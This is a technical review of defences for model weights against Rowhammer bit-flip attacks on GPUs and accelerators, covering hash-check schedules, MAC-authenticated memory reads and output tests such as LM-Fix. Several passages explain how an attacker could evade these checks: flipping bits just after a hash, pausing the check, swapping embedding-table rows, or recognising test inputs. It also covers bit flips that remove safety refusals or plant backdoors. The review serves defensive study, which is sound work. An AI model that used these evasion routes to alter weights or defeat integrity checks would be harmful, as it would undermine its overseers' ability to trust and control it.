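Wang and colleagues used a 2017 desktop processor without the SHA-256 instructions found in newer Intel and AMD processors. Sigstore timed its verification program on Falcon-7B, a 14 GB language model, using a server with 48 virtual processors. Verification took 11.8 seconds when the program hashed the files in sequence and 1.8 seconds when it hashed 1 GB pieces in parallel. Smaller pieces might have been faster still, because the model has only 14 pieces of 1 GB and most of the processors were idle. These timings come from single runs of an early version and include about 0.6 seconds that verification took even for a tiny model.

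On a machine with two virtual processors, verification took about two minutes whether or not the program split the files. That machine had only 4 GB of memory, so it had to read most of the model from disk, and the reading may have taken longer than the hashing.

Gan and Ghodsi report that an A100 GPU hashed GPT2-XL with SHA-256 up to 52.4 times as fast as the main processor. The main processor took at most 26 seconds to hash the model's 8.6 GB, so the GPU should have taken at most half a second.

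| Method | Speed | Time for 14 GB |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, desktop processor | 0.13 GB/s | 111 s |
| Sigstore, 48 virtual processors, in sequence | 1.2 GB/s | 11.8 s |
| Sigstore, 48 virtual processors, 1 GB pieces | 7.8 GB/s | 1.8 s |
| Gan and Ghodsi, A100 GPU, hash tree | at least 17 GB/s | at most 0.8 s |

The first and last times in the table are extrapolations from smaller models. The GPU figure doesn't include any slowdown of the model from sharing the GPU with the hashing.

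Spoczynski and Melara claim that hashing takes less than a millisecond per gigabyte, which would be over 1,000 GB/s. An RTX A6000 can read only 768 GB/s from its memory, so no hash on that card could be that fast. Deployers should measure the speed on their own hardware before relying on such a figure.

BLAKE3 is another option. It has a built-in hash tree, and its documentation on PyPI, the Python package site, shows how to spread the work over several threads. Multithreading can be slower for inputs under about 1 MB, according to the documentation, so it suits large weight matrices better than small tensors.

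### The gap between checking and using

A check shows that each block was intact when the program read it, but the block can change before the model uses it. If the main processor hashes the weights and then copies them to the GPU, an attacker can alter them on the way. Spoczynski and Melara remove this risk by hashing the weights on the GPU. A bit can still flip in GPU memory after the hash, so their claim that this eliminates the problem is too strong.

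BridgeHammer shows how an attacker could exploit such a gap. The attacker watches for the victim's program to reach a certain instruction, pauses the program, and hammers the memory. In the experiments, the pause took effect within 26 microseconds. Wang and colleagues' check detects this attack because the hash runs after the hammering. An attacker who knew about the check could try to pause the program right after the hash instead, or wait until after the first inference, because the check never runs again. Wang and colleagues claim only that their check detects the attack they tested.

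Checking the weights once at load is enough if nothing can alter the memory afterwards. Chantasantitam and colleagues apply the same reasoning to datasets, hashing data once if it stays in hardware-protected memory, but at every use if it stays on disk, where an attacker could change it at any time. Lin and colleagues note that NVIDIA's confidential computing mode gives a whole GPU to one customer, which prevents their GPUHammer attack because the attacker's data can't share a memory bank with the victim's. Random faults can still happen, so even a protected model benefits from an occasional check.

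### Choosing a schedule

For a check at regular intervals, let T be the time from the start of one pass to the start of the next and D the time one pass takes. If a block changes just after the program has read it, the program reads it again T seconds later. If it compares only the root, it may not notice until the pass ends, so

exposure window ≤ T + D.

Comparing each block as soon as it is hashed reduces this to T.

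A system that checks the weights on every request can hash them before or after the computation. Hashing them before misses any change made later in that request. Hashing them afterwards, and withholding the answer until the check passes, catches any change still present when the hash runs. Rowhammer bit flips normally persist until something rewrites the memory, but an attacker with write access could restore the original weights before the hash. Detecting such a temporary change requires checking each block of weights as the accelerator reads it.

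A program can also check a random fraction f of the blocks in each round. One altered block escapes a round with probability 1 − f, so if the choices are independent, it survives k rounds with probability

P(missed) = (1 − f)ᵏ.

If each round checks a random 1% of blocks, an altered block has a 50% chance of being caught within 69 rounds and a 99% chance within 459. Checking the blocks in a fixed order would always catch a lasting change within 100 rounds, but an attacker with write access who knows the order can alter a block just after its check and restore it before the next one. A compromise is to shuffle the blocks secretly before each pass. The longest wait for a block's next check is then 199 rounds, when the block comes first in one pass and last in the next.

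The table compares schedules for a 14 GB model, assuming 1.8 seconds to hash all of it and one request at a time, each taking 5 seconds to compute:

| Schedule | Longest use of altered weights | Added work |
|---|---|---|
| At load only | until the next reload | 1.8 s, once |
| Before each request | one request | 36% |
| After each request, holding back the answer | none released, if the change persists | 36% |
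| Whole model every 60 s | 61.8 s | 3% |
| 1% per second, fixed order | 100 s | 1.8% |
| 1% per second, new secret order each pass | 199 s | 1.8% |
| 1% per second, independent random choice | no limit; 99% caught within 459 s | 1.8% |

Random checks work much better against attacks that change many blocks. If m blocks have changed, k rounds of checks miss all of them with a probability of about (1 − f)ᵐᵏ. Ten flips in ten different blocks would be caught with 99% probability after 46 rounds instead of 459. BridgeHammer's backdoor in 8-bit ResNet-50 changes 342 of 6,599 memory pages, so a single check of a random 1% of the pages would catch it about 97% of the time. An attack that needs only one flip, like those that Guo and colleagues found in Llama-3.1-8B, would still take 459 rounds to catch with 99% probability.

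### Is Rowhammer too slow to need frequent checks?

Finding flippable cells can be slow. Lin and colleagues spent 30 hours on each of four memory banks to find GPUHammer's eight bit flips. An hourly check would seem frequent enough if an attacker had to do this search while the model was running.

However, because the flippable cells are fixed, the attacker can search for them beforehand in their own memory, release that memory, let the victim's program take it over, and hammer again. Lin and colleagues hammered each pattern for 128 milliseconds, which fits within the 250 milliseconds that customers who take turns on a GPU each get by default. In the attacks on image classifiers, 50 attempts took about 30 minutes per model, and on average eight attempts, or about five minutes, were enough to destroy almost all of the accuracy. GPUThor has since cut the search for flippable cells to about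 a minute.

An attacker may also be able to pause the check. BridgeHammer pauses the victim's program while it hammers, which would also pause any check running inside that program. A separate process or device should therefore run the timer and raise an alarm if a check is late.

A long search for flippable cells would hinder attackers more if they had to repeat it. Lin and colleagues suggest that the GPU driver could randomise which physical memory each program gets, so that an old map of these cells would no longer be useful. This randomisation would have delayed GPUHammer considerably but GPUThor much less.

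It is safer to set the interval between checks by how many wrong answers the deployer can accept. A server that answers ten requests per second and checks the whole model every 60 seconds could send about 618 answers from altered weights before a check detected the change.

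## Authenticating blocks of weights as the accelerator reads them

With periodic hashing, a model can use altered weights until the next check reaches them. Hardware can remove this delay by checking each block of weights as it enters the chip from DRAM. DRAM stores each block with a tag computed using a message authentication code (MAC). Whenever the accelerator reads a block, a circuit at the edge of the chip recomputes the tag and passes the block on only if the tags match. The accelerator then computes with the checked copy in on-chip SRAM, so an attacker who changes DRAM afterwards affects only later reads, which go through the same check.

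### One read, step by step

Someone first has to create the tags. A trusted loader verifies the model's signature, and the chip generates a secret key K that never leaves it. For each block, the chip computes

tag = MAC_K(data ‖ address ‖ version)

and writes the block and its tag to DRAM. The loader must verify the signature before this step, because a MAC protects altered weights just as well as clean ones.

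A read of a 512-byte block then goes as follows:

1. The accelerator requests the block at address 0x2000.
2. DRAM returns 512 bytes of data and a 16-byte tag.
3. The circuit computes the MAC over the data it received, the address in the request, and a version number from an on-chip register.
4. It compares the result with the tag from DRAM.
5. If they match, it releases the block to the arithmetic units. If not, it discards the block and stops the inference.

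In step 3, the address and version must come from inside the chip. If DRAM supplied them along with the block, an attacker could copy them too.

### Why the tag covers the address and the version

If the tag covered only the data, an attacker could swap the blocks at 0x2000 and 0x2200, along with their tags. Both blocks would pass the check, and the model would run with correct weights in the wrong places. When the tag also covers the address, the circuit reading 0x2000 computes the MAC of that address and the data moved from 0x2200. The result doesn't match the tag, because the chip made that tag with address 0x2200.

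A tag that covers a block's physical address isn't enough if an attacker can change the chip's page tables, as GPUBreach did on the A6000. A corrupted page table makes the accelerator request the wrong physical address, and the block stored there has a valid tag for that address. The tag should therefore also cover the block's place in the model, taken from a source that the attacker can't alter. In the accelerator design in *SeDA* (Xuan, Wang and colleagues, 2025), the tag covers the layer number and the block's index within the layer.

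The version number prevents a replay, in which an attacker puts back old data. Suppose a deployer replaces version 7 of a model with version 8, using the same key and addresses. An attacker who saved a block of version 7 with its tag can restore both. The old tag still matches the data, address and key, so the check fails only because the on-chip register now holds version 8.

Choosing a new key for every load also makes old tags useless. The accelerator in *GuardNN* (Hua, Umar and colleagues, 2020) uses both new keys and counters. At the start of each session, it picks a new memory key and resets its counters to zero. It then increases a weight counter with every load. The new key is essential because the counter repeats old values after a reset.

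### Why constant weights need no tree of counters

A general-purpose processor can write to each block of memory a different number of times, so each block needs its own version number. Intel's SGX, which protects part of a processor's memory, uses a 56-bit number for every 64 bytes. At that rate, the version numbers for 16 GB of memory take up another 1.75 GB (11%), which is far too much to keep on the chip. If they are kept in DRAM instead, an attacker can restore an old number together with the old block and tag. The processor therefore also has to authenticate the version numbers, using a tree whose root stays on the chip.

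The tree gets deeper as memory grows. In *MgX* (Hua, Umar and colleagues, 2020), trees with eight branches per node need four levels to cover 128 MB and six to cover 8 GB. A read may have to fetch and check a node at each level. Caching recently checked nodes helps less with neural networks than with ordinary programs, because a network streams through large amounts of data before returning to the same block.

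During inference, the accelerator writes each weight once, when it loads the model, and then only reads it. All the weights can therefore share one version number in an on-chip register, without a tree. The network's intermediate results change, but in a fixed pattern, so MgX forms their version numbers from a count of inputs and the layer number. Its only extra state is two registers. The version numbers don't have to be secret, but an attacker must not be able to change them.

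In the published version, *MGX* (Hua, Umar and colleagues, 2022), conventional protection increased memory traffic during inference by an average of 36.1%. Fetching version numbers could account for much more of this increase than fetching MACs. In simulation, MGX slowed inference by 3.2%, including the effect of encryption. For GuardNN, Hua and colleagues report 2.4% more traffic, compared with 35.3% for conventional protection. They give the average slowdown as "1.05%", but this is probably a misprint for 1.05 times, or 5%, because their comparison table gives the figure for one of the networks that way.

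The 2020 version of MGX reported a slowdown of less than 1%, but on a different simulated accelerator and with tags that covered 1 KB each. Some layers on that accelerator spent more time on arithmetic than on memory access, so the extra reads didn't delay them. Memory speed mostly limits a language model generating text for one user, so the figures from chips limited by memory speed are a better guide to how much authentication would slow it.

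### How large a block should be

A tag adds its own length divided by the length of the block, both to storage and to the traffic of each full read. With 16-byte tags and 7 GB of weights:

| Block | Added by tags | Size of all tags | Cycles to receive a block at 4 bytes per cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 bytes | 25% | 1.75 GB | 16 |
| 512 bytes | 3.1% | 219 MB | 128 |
| 8 KiB | 0.2% | 14 MB | 2,048 |

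Larger blocks need less tag traffic, but the circuit can't finish a MAC until the whole block has arrived. If the accelerator waits for the check, it needs a buffer that holds at least one block, and usually two, so that it can compute with one block while the next arrives. Eight-byte tags add half as much traffic as 16-byte tags at any block size and give an attacker a 2⁻⁶⁴ chance of success per guess.

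Large blocks also waste bandwidth when the accelerator needs only a small part of one. *Tessera*, the design for encrypted weights mentioned earlier, lists 128 bytes as a typical read for the parameters of a normalization layer. Checking those 128 bytes requires reading the whole block that contains them, which is 4 times as much data as needed with 512-byte blocks and 64 times as much with 8 KiB blocks. Packing small tensors together and reading them in one go avoids most of this waste.

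Qi and colleagues compared block sizes on a simulated accelerator that receives 4 bytes per cycle and waits for each check. The table gives the slowest of ten test cases:

| Tag and block | Added traffic | Buffer per stream | Added time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 bytes per 256 bytes | 3.1% | 0.25 KiB | 6.1% |
| 8 bytes per 512 bytes | 1.6% | 0.5 KiB | 4.4% |
| 16 bytes per 8 KiB | 0.2% | 32 KiB | 3.1% |

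The largest blocks were the fastest despite the longer wait, because the accelerator read the weights in order and could overlap one block's check with other work. They required a much bigger buffer, with room for two blocks, which are 16 KiB each when the same scheme is used for 8-bit weights. The result assumes that every tag arrives before the circuit needs it.

For SeDA, Xuan and colleagues simulated 13 networks on models of a server chip, Google's first TPU, and a phone chip, Samsung's Exynos 990. The schemes they compared use 8-byte tags and also encrypt the data:

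| Protection | Slowdown, server chip | Slowdown, phone chip |
|---|---|---|
| Tags and a version tree, 64-byte blocks | 22.0% | 21.1% |
| Tags only, as in MGX, 64-byte blocks | 10.9% | 11.0% |
| Tags and a version tree, 512-byte blocks | 8.5% | 5.8% |
| Tags only, as in MGX, 512-byte blocks | 4.3% | 2.9% |
| SeDA, one tag per layer | under 1% | close to zero |

Removing the tree roughly halves the slowdown. Moving from 64-byte to 512-byte blocks cuts the slowdown by about 60% on the server chip and by more than 70% on the phone chip, so larger blocks are the better choice if only one of these changes is possible.

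These simulations use slow memory by current standards. The server chip in the SeDA tests receives 20 GB/s, while an RTX A6000 reads 768 GB/s. The MAC circuits have to keep up with the memory, so a faster card needs more of them. GuardNN cites a small AES circuit that processes about 0.12 GB/s, occupies 0.0031 mm² and uses 3.85 mW. Matching the A6000 would take about 6,200 of these, which would occupy 19 mm² and use 24 W in the same 28-nanometre process. A newer process would reduce both. The estimate covers one AES operation for every 16 bytes, so a design that uses AES for both encryption and the MAC would need about twice as many circuits.

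### Computing first and holding back the result

An accelerator can also start computing with a block before the check finishes, and withhold the result until it passes. The check then delays only the output, and a tag can cover far more data because the chip doesn't have to buffer all of it. Shrivastava and Sarangi (2022), in *Seculator*, proposed keeping security records only for the current layer and the current tile, the portion of a layer that the chip processes at one time. Their later design, Securator, checks a whole layer at once. According to Xuan and colleagues, it computes a MAC for each 32-byte block and combines them with XOR:

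L = T₁ ⊕ T₂ ⊕ … ⊕ Tₙ.

The chip needs to store only L, one value per layer, and can XOR the block tags in any order as the data arrive. But if the tags cover only the data, an attacker can rearrange the blocks of a layer without changing L. Equal tags also cancel, so the attacker could replace two identical blocks with two copies of any other block. SeDA prevents both attacks by including the address, version, layer and block index in each block's tag. XOR is then safer than the public sum of digests in Sentry, because an attacker without the key can't compute the block tags and search for a combination that cancels.

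Each block must still enter the XOR exactly once. Tiles often overlap, so an accelerator may read the same block twice during a layer. If the circuit added the block's tag both times, the two would cancel and the block would have no protection. Xuan and colleagues criticise Securator for ignoring overlapping tiles and the different ways neighbouring layers divide their data. They choose SeDA's block size with SecureLoop, a 2023 search method that, according to Qi and colleagues, optimises the block size and the order of computation together. SecureLoop itself waits for each check before using the data.

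With one tag per layer, SeDA increased memory traffic by 0.12% on the server chip and 0.03% on the phone chip. It can also use a single tag for all the weights, but then the check finishes only at the end of the inference. For a language model that reads 7 GB of weights per token at 768 GB/s, the system would have to hold back each token for about 9 milliseconds, until the check finished.

A follow-up, *Towards Secure and Efficient DNN Accelerators via Hardware-Software Co-Design* (Xuan, Xuan and colleagues, 2026), adds a tag for each tile, a unit larger than a block and smaller than a layer. It claims a 12.3% speedup and an 87.6% improvement in energy efficiency over earlier secure designs, so these figures don't measure the overhead of protection relative to an unprotected chip.

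Qi and colleagues tested both approaches on Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model, at 4 bytes per cycle. Computing before the check, with one tag per 8 KiB of 4-bit weights, added 0.25% to the time for reading and processing all the weights. Waiting for the check, with an 8-byte tag per 512 bytes, added 1.76%. These increases are close to the extra traffic from the tags, which was 0.2% for the first approach and 1.6% for the second.

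### What can go wrong before the check finishes

Discarding a bad result doesn't undo the side effects of computing it. The most direct danger is a memory request that depends on unchecked data. In a mixture-of-experts model, for example, a small layer chooses which of several large sets of weights to read next. If an attacker alters that layer, its choice reaches the memory bus before the check fails. Someone watching the bus can see which addresses the chip reads, and over many attempts may learn something about the user's input. Differences in timing or power use can leak information in the same way.

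Holding back such requests prevents the leak but adds delay. Language models that store their KV cache in pages use a table to find each page, so the address of the next read depends on the contents of the table. When Qi and colleagues made those lookups wait for the tag of an 8 KiB block, the overhead of the compute-first design rose by about six percentage points.

A layer's output often doesn't fit on the chip, so the accelerator may also write part of it to DRAM before it has finished checking the layer's weights. It gives this output a new, valid tag, so later reads will accept the data even if they came from altered weights. If the check then fails, the chip has to abandon the whole inference. The version numbers in MGX include the input count, so the chip can't mistake leftover results for those of the next input. A KV cache is harder to clean up because later tokens reuse it. The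 system must either delete every entry computed since the last successful check or withhold new entries until the check passes.

Most of these problems can be avoided by letting unchecked data enter the arithmetic units but keeping any result or address computed from them on the chip until the data pass the check. Qi and colleagues hold back writes in an output buffer, which is 16 KiB in their text-generation tests, and the arithmetic units stop when it is full. Their own design, SILK, allows requests that depend on unchecked data after a short preliminary check, but still holds back results until the full check passes.

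Designers also have to prove that the rule covers every path out of the chip, including error handling and interrupts. Waiting for the check before computing is easier to verify because unchecked data never get past the buffer. Waiting suits a first implementation or a model with many data-dependent reads. Computing first works best for long, predictable streams of weights on a chip with little buffer space.

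### Encryption without authentication

*Tessera* proposes a circuit between DRAM and the accelerator that decrypts each 64-byte line as it arrives. This would also be the right place to check the weights, but the circuit only decrypts them. It uses AES in counter mode, which computes the keystream from the key and a counter derived from the address, so the circuit can do this while it waits for the data. On three test machines, computing the keystream in software took between 4 and 17 nanoseconds, and a read from DRAM took between 39 and 72 nanoseconds. From these timings, *Tessera* projects that the accelerator would keep 98.4% of its memory bandwidth, but nobody has built the chip.

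An attacker can still alter the weights, because flipping an encrypted bit flips the same bit of the decrypted weight. Moving a block to a different address makes it decrypt to noise, because the counter no longer matches. The circuit doesn't check for this, so the accelerator computes with the noise without reporting an error.

Encryption makes a Rowhammer attack somewhat less predictable. A vulnerable cell flips in only one direction, and encryption makes the stored bit equally likely to be 0 or 1. An attacker who can't read the encrypted data therefore has about an even chance that a given cell holds the value it can flip. On average, this halves the number of cells the attacker can use, which is a small obstacle on a card with as many vulnerable cells as GPUThor found.

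*Tessera* proposes a MAC for each line and a hash tree, but constant weights don't need the tree. Block size matters more. A 16-byte tag on every 64-byte line would increase traffic by 25% and reduce useful bandwidth from 98.4% to about 79%. One tag per 512-byte block would leave about 95%, but would require a larger buffer and waste more on small reads.

### What present hardware offers

Deployers cannot buy any of these accelerator designs as a chip. GuardNN's prototype, which runs on a reprogrammable chip, encrypts memory but does not authenticate it, and is up to 3.1% slower than the unprotected version. The overheads for MGX, SeDA, Qi and colleagues' designs, and GuardNN with authentication all come from simulation.

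Intel's SGX, a commercial product, used MACs, version numbers and a tree, but to protect the main processor's memory. When Hua and colleagues wrote the GuardNN paper, SGX could protect only 128 MB, and neural networks ran 5 to 20 times slower in it.

Vendors offer memory encryption more widely than memory authentication. *Tessera* lists AMD's Secure Memory Encryption and Intel's Total Memory Encryption, which encrypt a computer's DRAM. It also says that NVIDIA's H100 provides memory encryption in its confidential computing mode, but doesn't specify whether the H100 encrypts its own HBM or only the data that travel between the card and the host. Neither form of encryption would show that the card authenticates each block as it reads it.

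With error correction off, the RTX A6000 computed with weights that GPUHammer had altered, so it doesn't authenticate its memory in that configuration. For any other accelerator, a deployer should check that the vendor's documentation for the exact model and operating mode says the chip verifies a MAC on data read from its attached memory and that this check also detects old data. Terms such as "encrypted" or "confidential" aren't enough. Without such a statement, it is safer to assume that altered weights will reach the arithmetic units and to hash the weights repeatedly in software.

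## Checking the weights through the model's outputs

Deployers without authenticated memory have to check the weights in software. Instead of hashing the stored bytes, a program can run the model on a fixed input and compare the result with one saved from the clean model. This test uses the same caches and arithmetic circuits as a real request, so it can also detect faults in them. However, some changes to the weights don't affect the result, so the test misses them.

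### A layer's output is a checksum

A linear layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights. If the matrix has the rows (5, −12) and (30, 7) and the input is (2, 1), the two outputs are

2 · 5 + 1 · (−12) = −2 and 2 · 30 + 1 · 7 = 67.

Each output is a checksum of one row, with the input supplying the multipliers. RADAR's masked sum is the special case in which every multiplier is 1 or −1. Flipping the MSB of the 5 turns it into −123 and changes the first output to −258, so the test catches it. The changes in this table escape:

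| Change | Input | Row's output, clean and altered | Why the test misses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| −12 becomes 116 | (2, 0) | 10 and 10 | The altered weight is multiplied by zero |
| 5 becomes −123 | (2, 1) | 0 and 0 | The next step (ReLU) replaces negative numbers with zero |
| 30 becomes 94 | (4, 2) | 127 and 127 | The layer caps its outputs at 127 |
| 7 becomes 6 | (9, 1) | 276 and 276 | BF16 rounds 277 to 276 |
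| 30 becomes 94 and 7 becomes −121 | (2, 1) | 67 and 67 | The two changes cancel |

If ΔW is the change to the weight matrix and x is the input, a test with exact arithmetic misses the change when ΔW x = 0. A secret random input makes this unlikely. Suppose the tester picks each entry of x at random from k values, and one row of the matrix contains an altered weight. Once the other entries of x are fixed, at most one value of the entry that multiplies this weight can make the row's changes cancel, so the test misses them with a probability of at most 1/k. This bound applies to a layer that is tested directly, but in a complete model the deeper layers receive the outputs of earlier layers, which the tester can't choose freely.

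### LM-Fix

*LM-Fix* (Tahmasivand, Zahran and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to language models. It runs the model on a fixed sequence of tokens and saves the scores that the last layer assigns to the possible next tokens. When a user sends a prompt, the program generates an answer, runs the fixed sequence again, and releases the answer only if the new scores match the saved ones exactly. If they don't, LM-Fix tries to repair the weights.

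To measure coverage, the share of flips that the test catches, Tahmasivand and colleagues injected 500,000 random single flips into each of ten models. They measured overhead on an A100 GPU with answers of up to 200 tokens and a check after every answer:

| Model | Coverage, 1 token | 10 tokens | 200 tokens | 1,000 tokens | Added time, 200 tokens | Added time, 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
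| Llama 3.2 1B, FP32 | 47.6% | 84.4% | 96.6% | 98.9% | 7.7% | 28.9% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, FP16 | 25.7% | 73.7% | 95.1% | 98.8% | 2.3% | 9.0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, FP8 | 8.1% | 68.4% | 97.1% | 99.2% | 2.2% | 8.9% |
| Phi 4 mini, INT8 | 34.8% | 96.7% | 99.8% | 99.9% | 1.4% | 4.5% |
| Qwen 2 7B, BF16 | 14.2% | 65.8% | 91.4% | 96.8% | 3.4% | 12.5% |
| Mistral 2 7B, FP32 | 46.2% | 80.8% | 93.7% | 98.0% | 4.7% | 16.2% |
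| Llama 3.1 8B, BF16 | 18.9% | 69.1% | 93.6% | 98.1% | 4.0% | 17.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B, FP16 | 36.1% | 71.4% | 93.3% | 98.7% | 2.4% | 9.7% |
| Llama 2 13B, FP16 | 24.3% | 67.0% | 91.1% | 97.7% | 1.0% | 3.5% |
| QwQ 30B, FP8 | 9.6% | 72.3% | 95.7% | 97.5% | 2.8% | 9.2% |

Longer inputs catch more flips because each token multiplies the weights by different numbers, and a change goes undetected only if it doesn't show in the output for any token. The extra tokens add little time, since the GPU can process them in parallel and use each weight it reads for many tokens.

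The paper's abstract gives LM-Fix's detection rate for single flips as over 94%, and its overhead for a 200-token input. At that length, the average detection rate over the ten models is 94.7%, but five of them fall below 94%, including Llama 2 13B at 91.1% and Qwen 2 7B at 91.4%. Elsewhere the paper gives the rate at the same length as over 98%, but only Phi 4 mini reaches that. Detection improves quickly with more flips. If each flip in Llama 2 13B independently had an 8.9% chance of escaping detection, two flips would both escape less than 1% of the time.

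The percentage of added time depends on the length of the answers. A 200-token test takes about as long as writing between 2 and 15 tokens, depending on the model. If the answers were only 20 tokens long, checking every one would increase the total time by roughly 10% to 77%.

Even a long input leaves part of a language model unused. The embedding table has one row for each token in the vocabulary, and the model reads only the rows for the tokens it receives. In Llama 3.1 8B, the table has about 128,000 rows and holds 6.5% of the weights. A 1,000-token input uses less than 1% of those rows, so if the test flips had been spread evenly over all the weights, coverage could not have exceeded about 94%. The reported 98.1% suggests that few or none of the flips were in this table. Mixture-of-experts models have a similar gap, because the test skips any set of weights that the model doesn't select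 for the fixed input.

### Jailbreaks and the flips that LM-Fix misses

Tahmasivand and colleagues also tested LM-Fix against two published attacks that remove a model's safety refusals, PrisonBreak and one by Zahran and colleagues, using 5, 10, 20 and 25 bit flips. LM-Fix detected all of them. This is limited evidence, because they tested only the FP8 version of Llama 3.2 3B, where a 200-token input already catches 97.1% of random single flips. At that rate, five independent random flips would all escape detection about once in 50 million attempts. The two attacks also weren't designed to avoid the check.

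The paper calls the missed flips "Silent Safe Bit-Flips". Most of them are in the low-order bits, and they caused no meaningful change in perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts ordinary text. If P(xᵢ) is the probability that the model gives to the i-th of N tokens, then

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ log P(xᵢ)).

This is good evidence that accidental flips the test misses usually do little harm. A missed change could still be harmful, though, because an attacker doesn't choose flips at random. Perplexity is also an average, so it can miss damage confined to a few inputs, such as the single false answer that the *TFL* attack introduces.

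An attacker can easily evade the test by changing the embedding table. If the attacker replaces the row for an uncommon word with the row for a different word, the model processes the uncommon word as the other word in every prompt. A test input without the uncommon word still produces exactly the same scores, provided that the model uses a separate table for its output. This attack needs no cancellation or rounding, and a longer test input helps only if it contains the uncommon word.

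Keeping the test input secret makes it harder for an attacker to find weight changes that the test misses. But an attacker who can read GPU memory can copy the input while the test runs, then search for damaging changes that preserve the saved scores. Tahmasivand and colleagues didn't test against an attacker who knows the input.

### Getting exactly the same result twice

An exact comparison works only if intact weights always produce the same output bits for the same input. Floating-point arithmetic doesn't guarantee this, because rounding depends on the order of additions. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) uses the numbers 0.1, −0.1 and 0.2 as an example. In BF16, adding them in that order gives about 0.2002, but adding 0.1 and 0.2 first gives about 0.2012.

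A GPU adds thousands of products for each output, and the order of the additions can affect rounding. Servers combine requests from several users into a batch to save time. *LLM-42* (2026) explains that the GPU's low-level programs, called kernels, divide up the additions differently for different batch sizes. The small rounding differences carry through the layers and can change the words in an answer. If they change the scores at all, a test that requires an exact match would raise a false alarm.

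*The Token Not Taken* (2026), citing work by the company Thinking Machines Lab, notes that the same kernel can still give identical results for inputs of the same shape. The program should therefore run the test by itself, with a fixed length and batch size. Tahmasivand and colleagues suggest that the test could also run in a batch with users' requests, but that would cause false alarms unless the kernels give the same result at every batch size. Thinking Machines Lab has written such kernels, and *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports that they produced identical outputs in 1,000 runs of Qwen3-8B. The kernels also reduced throughput by about 61.5%, which is a large loss to accept on every request when the test can run alone.

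A reference value from one type of GPU may not work on another. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues explain in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) that the software chooses different kernels for different GPUs. They used kernels that fix the order of additions for each problem shape, and got identical results from the linear layers on three generations of NVIDIA GPUs. Without such kernels, a deployer should save a separate reference for each combination of GPU type, software version and number of GPUs, and make new ones from verified weights after an update.

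Allowing a small difference between the scores would avoid false alarms but would also let small weight changes pass. Integer arithmetic is better where the hardware supports it, because integer sums don't depend on the order of addition as long as they don't overflow. But even in an 8-bit model, some steps usually remain in floating point.

### Choosing inputs that react to changes

Researchers used fixed-input tests on image classifiers several years before LM-Fix. In *Deterministic and Statistical Strategies to Protect ANNs against Fault Injection Attacks*, Köylü, Reinbrecht and colleagues (2021) saved an image classifier's 1,000 output probabilities for a reference image. They caught between 64% and 84% of single random faults in three networks, and at least 98.6% of cases with five faults, with no false alarms. They attribute the misses mainly to faults that disappear inside the network,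 for example when ReLU turns a negative number into zero.

Running this test with every classification doubles the computing time, because a classifier needs only one pass per image. A language model needs many passes to write an answer, so one more adds much less. Köylü and colleagues report that the test caught practically every fault that changed a classification. However, they appear to have used each image as its own reference. A fault that changes an image's label also changes its probabilities, so this result is little evidence that the test catches faults that affect only other images.

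A carefully chosen input can detect more than an ordinary one. He, Zhang and Lee (2018), in *VerIDeep*, designed such inputs for customers who can use their model only through a cloud provider's interface. They start with a natural image and adjust it to increase

S(x) = ‖∂f(W, x)/∂W‖²,

where f is the model's output and W the weights they want to check. The derivative measures how much a small change in each weight affects the output, so a large S(x) means that the output reacts strongly to changes. The adjusted image has to stay close to the original.

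If a neuron's output is zero, small changes to the weights that multiply this output have no effect, however large S(x) is. He and colleagues therefore choose a set of images that together activate as many neurons as possible. In a face recogniser, ten images activated 80.5% of the 4,096 neurons they counted. Using only the label the model returned, they detected a backdoor in this model 94.1% of the time with one image and 99.8% with two. They found it harder to detect that a provider had compressed another model's weights from 32 bits to 8, succeeding 50% of the time with one image and 99.1% with five.

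Rounded outputs can hide changes too. For the compressed model, returning the top label's probability, rounded to two decimal places, along with the label didn't improve detection with one image, because most of these probabilities rounded to 100%. Returning the top three labels raised detection to 100%. These results come from retrained or compressed models, in which many weights had changed, so they don't show how well the method detects a few bit flips.

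*RESF* (Hu, Bai and colleagues, 2025) adapts the approach to language models that return only sampled text. It uses prompts whose next token is nearly certain but whose token probabilities change sharply when the weights change. A statistical test then distinguishes altered weights from ordinary sampling randomness. With five prompts, the method detected up to 98.8% of light fine-tuning changes. But *The Fingerprinting Paradox* (Hoque, Riya and colleagues, 2026) shows that a dishonest provider can often recognise specially designed test inputs and answer them with an unaltered copy of the model.

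### Measuring power instead of reading the output

On a microcontroller, a tester can check the weights without knowing them by comparing power consumption instead of outputs. In *Michscan*, Paul and Zuzak (2025) measured the voltage across a small resistor while an Arm Cortex-M4 chip ran the model on a fixed input. They first recorded 500 runs of the clean model, filtered out most of the noise, and kept one run as a template. To check the device later, the tester records a few more runs and uses a statistical test to see whether they match the template as closely as the clean runs did.

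With five runs per check, Michscan caught all 1,200 altered versions of four small models and raised no false alarms on 400 clean cases. The altered versions included backdoors, models retrained on wrong labels, and models with four parameters changed by a bit-flip attack. With three runs, it caught between 9% and 27% of the bit-flip attacks and raised false alarms on between 26% and 77% of clean cases. False alarms should be extremely rare at the strict threshold Paul and Zuzak set, so the statistical test is unreliable with three runs.

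The deployer has to record a new template for each device, and again after every change to the model, while the device is known to be clean. A hardware failure or a change in temperature can also raise an alarm. Paul and Zuzak assume that the device runs only the model, which rules out most shared computers.

### When to use an output test instead of a hash

An output test can find faults that a hash of the weights can't. When GPUBreach altered NVIDIA's matrix library, a hash of the weights would still have matched, but a test that used the altered code would very probably have given a different result. The same is true of a damaged arithmetic circuit or a bad value in a cache, if the fault is present during the test. To detect altered code, the program that compares the results must run where the attacker can't change it.

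A hash is better than an output check at detecting changes that an attacker has chosen. It covers every stored bit, including embedding rows that the test input doesn't use, and finding different weights with the same SHA-256 digest is infeasible. The digest also depends only on the stored bytes, so batch size and GPU type don't affect it.

A deployer can run a short output test before releasing each answer, which catches most damaging random faults quickly, and hash all the weights in memory at longer intervals, which catches lasting changes that the output test misses. The program should hash the embedding table and rarely used experts more often, because the output test may never reach them.

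## Recovering after a failed check

When a check fails, the program has to keep wrong answers away from users and get the clean weights back. A sensible order is:

1. Hold the output. Stop sending answers, including partly written ones, and treat every answer since the last successful check as suspect. For a language model, also delete the KV cache entries from that period, because later tokens would reuse them.
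2. Find the altered part and save a copy of it as evidence.
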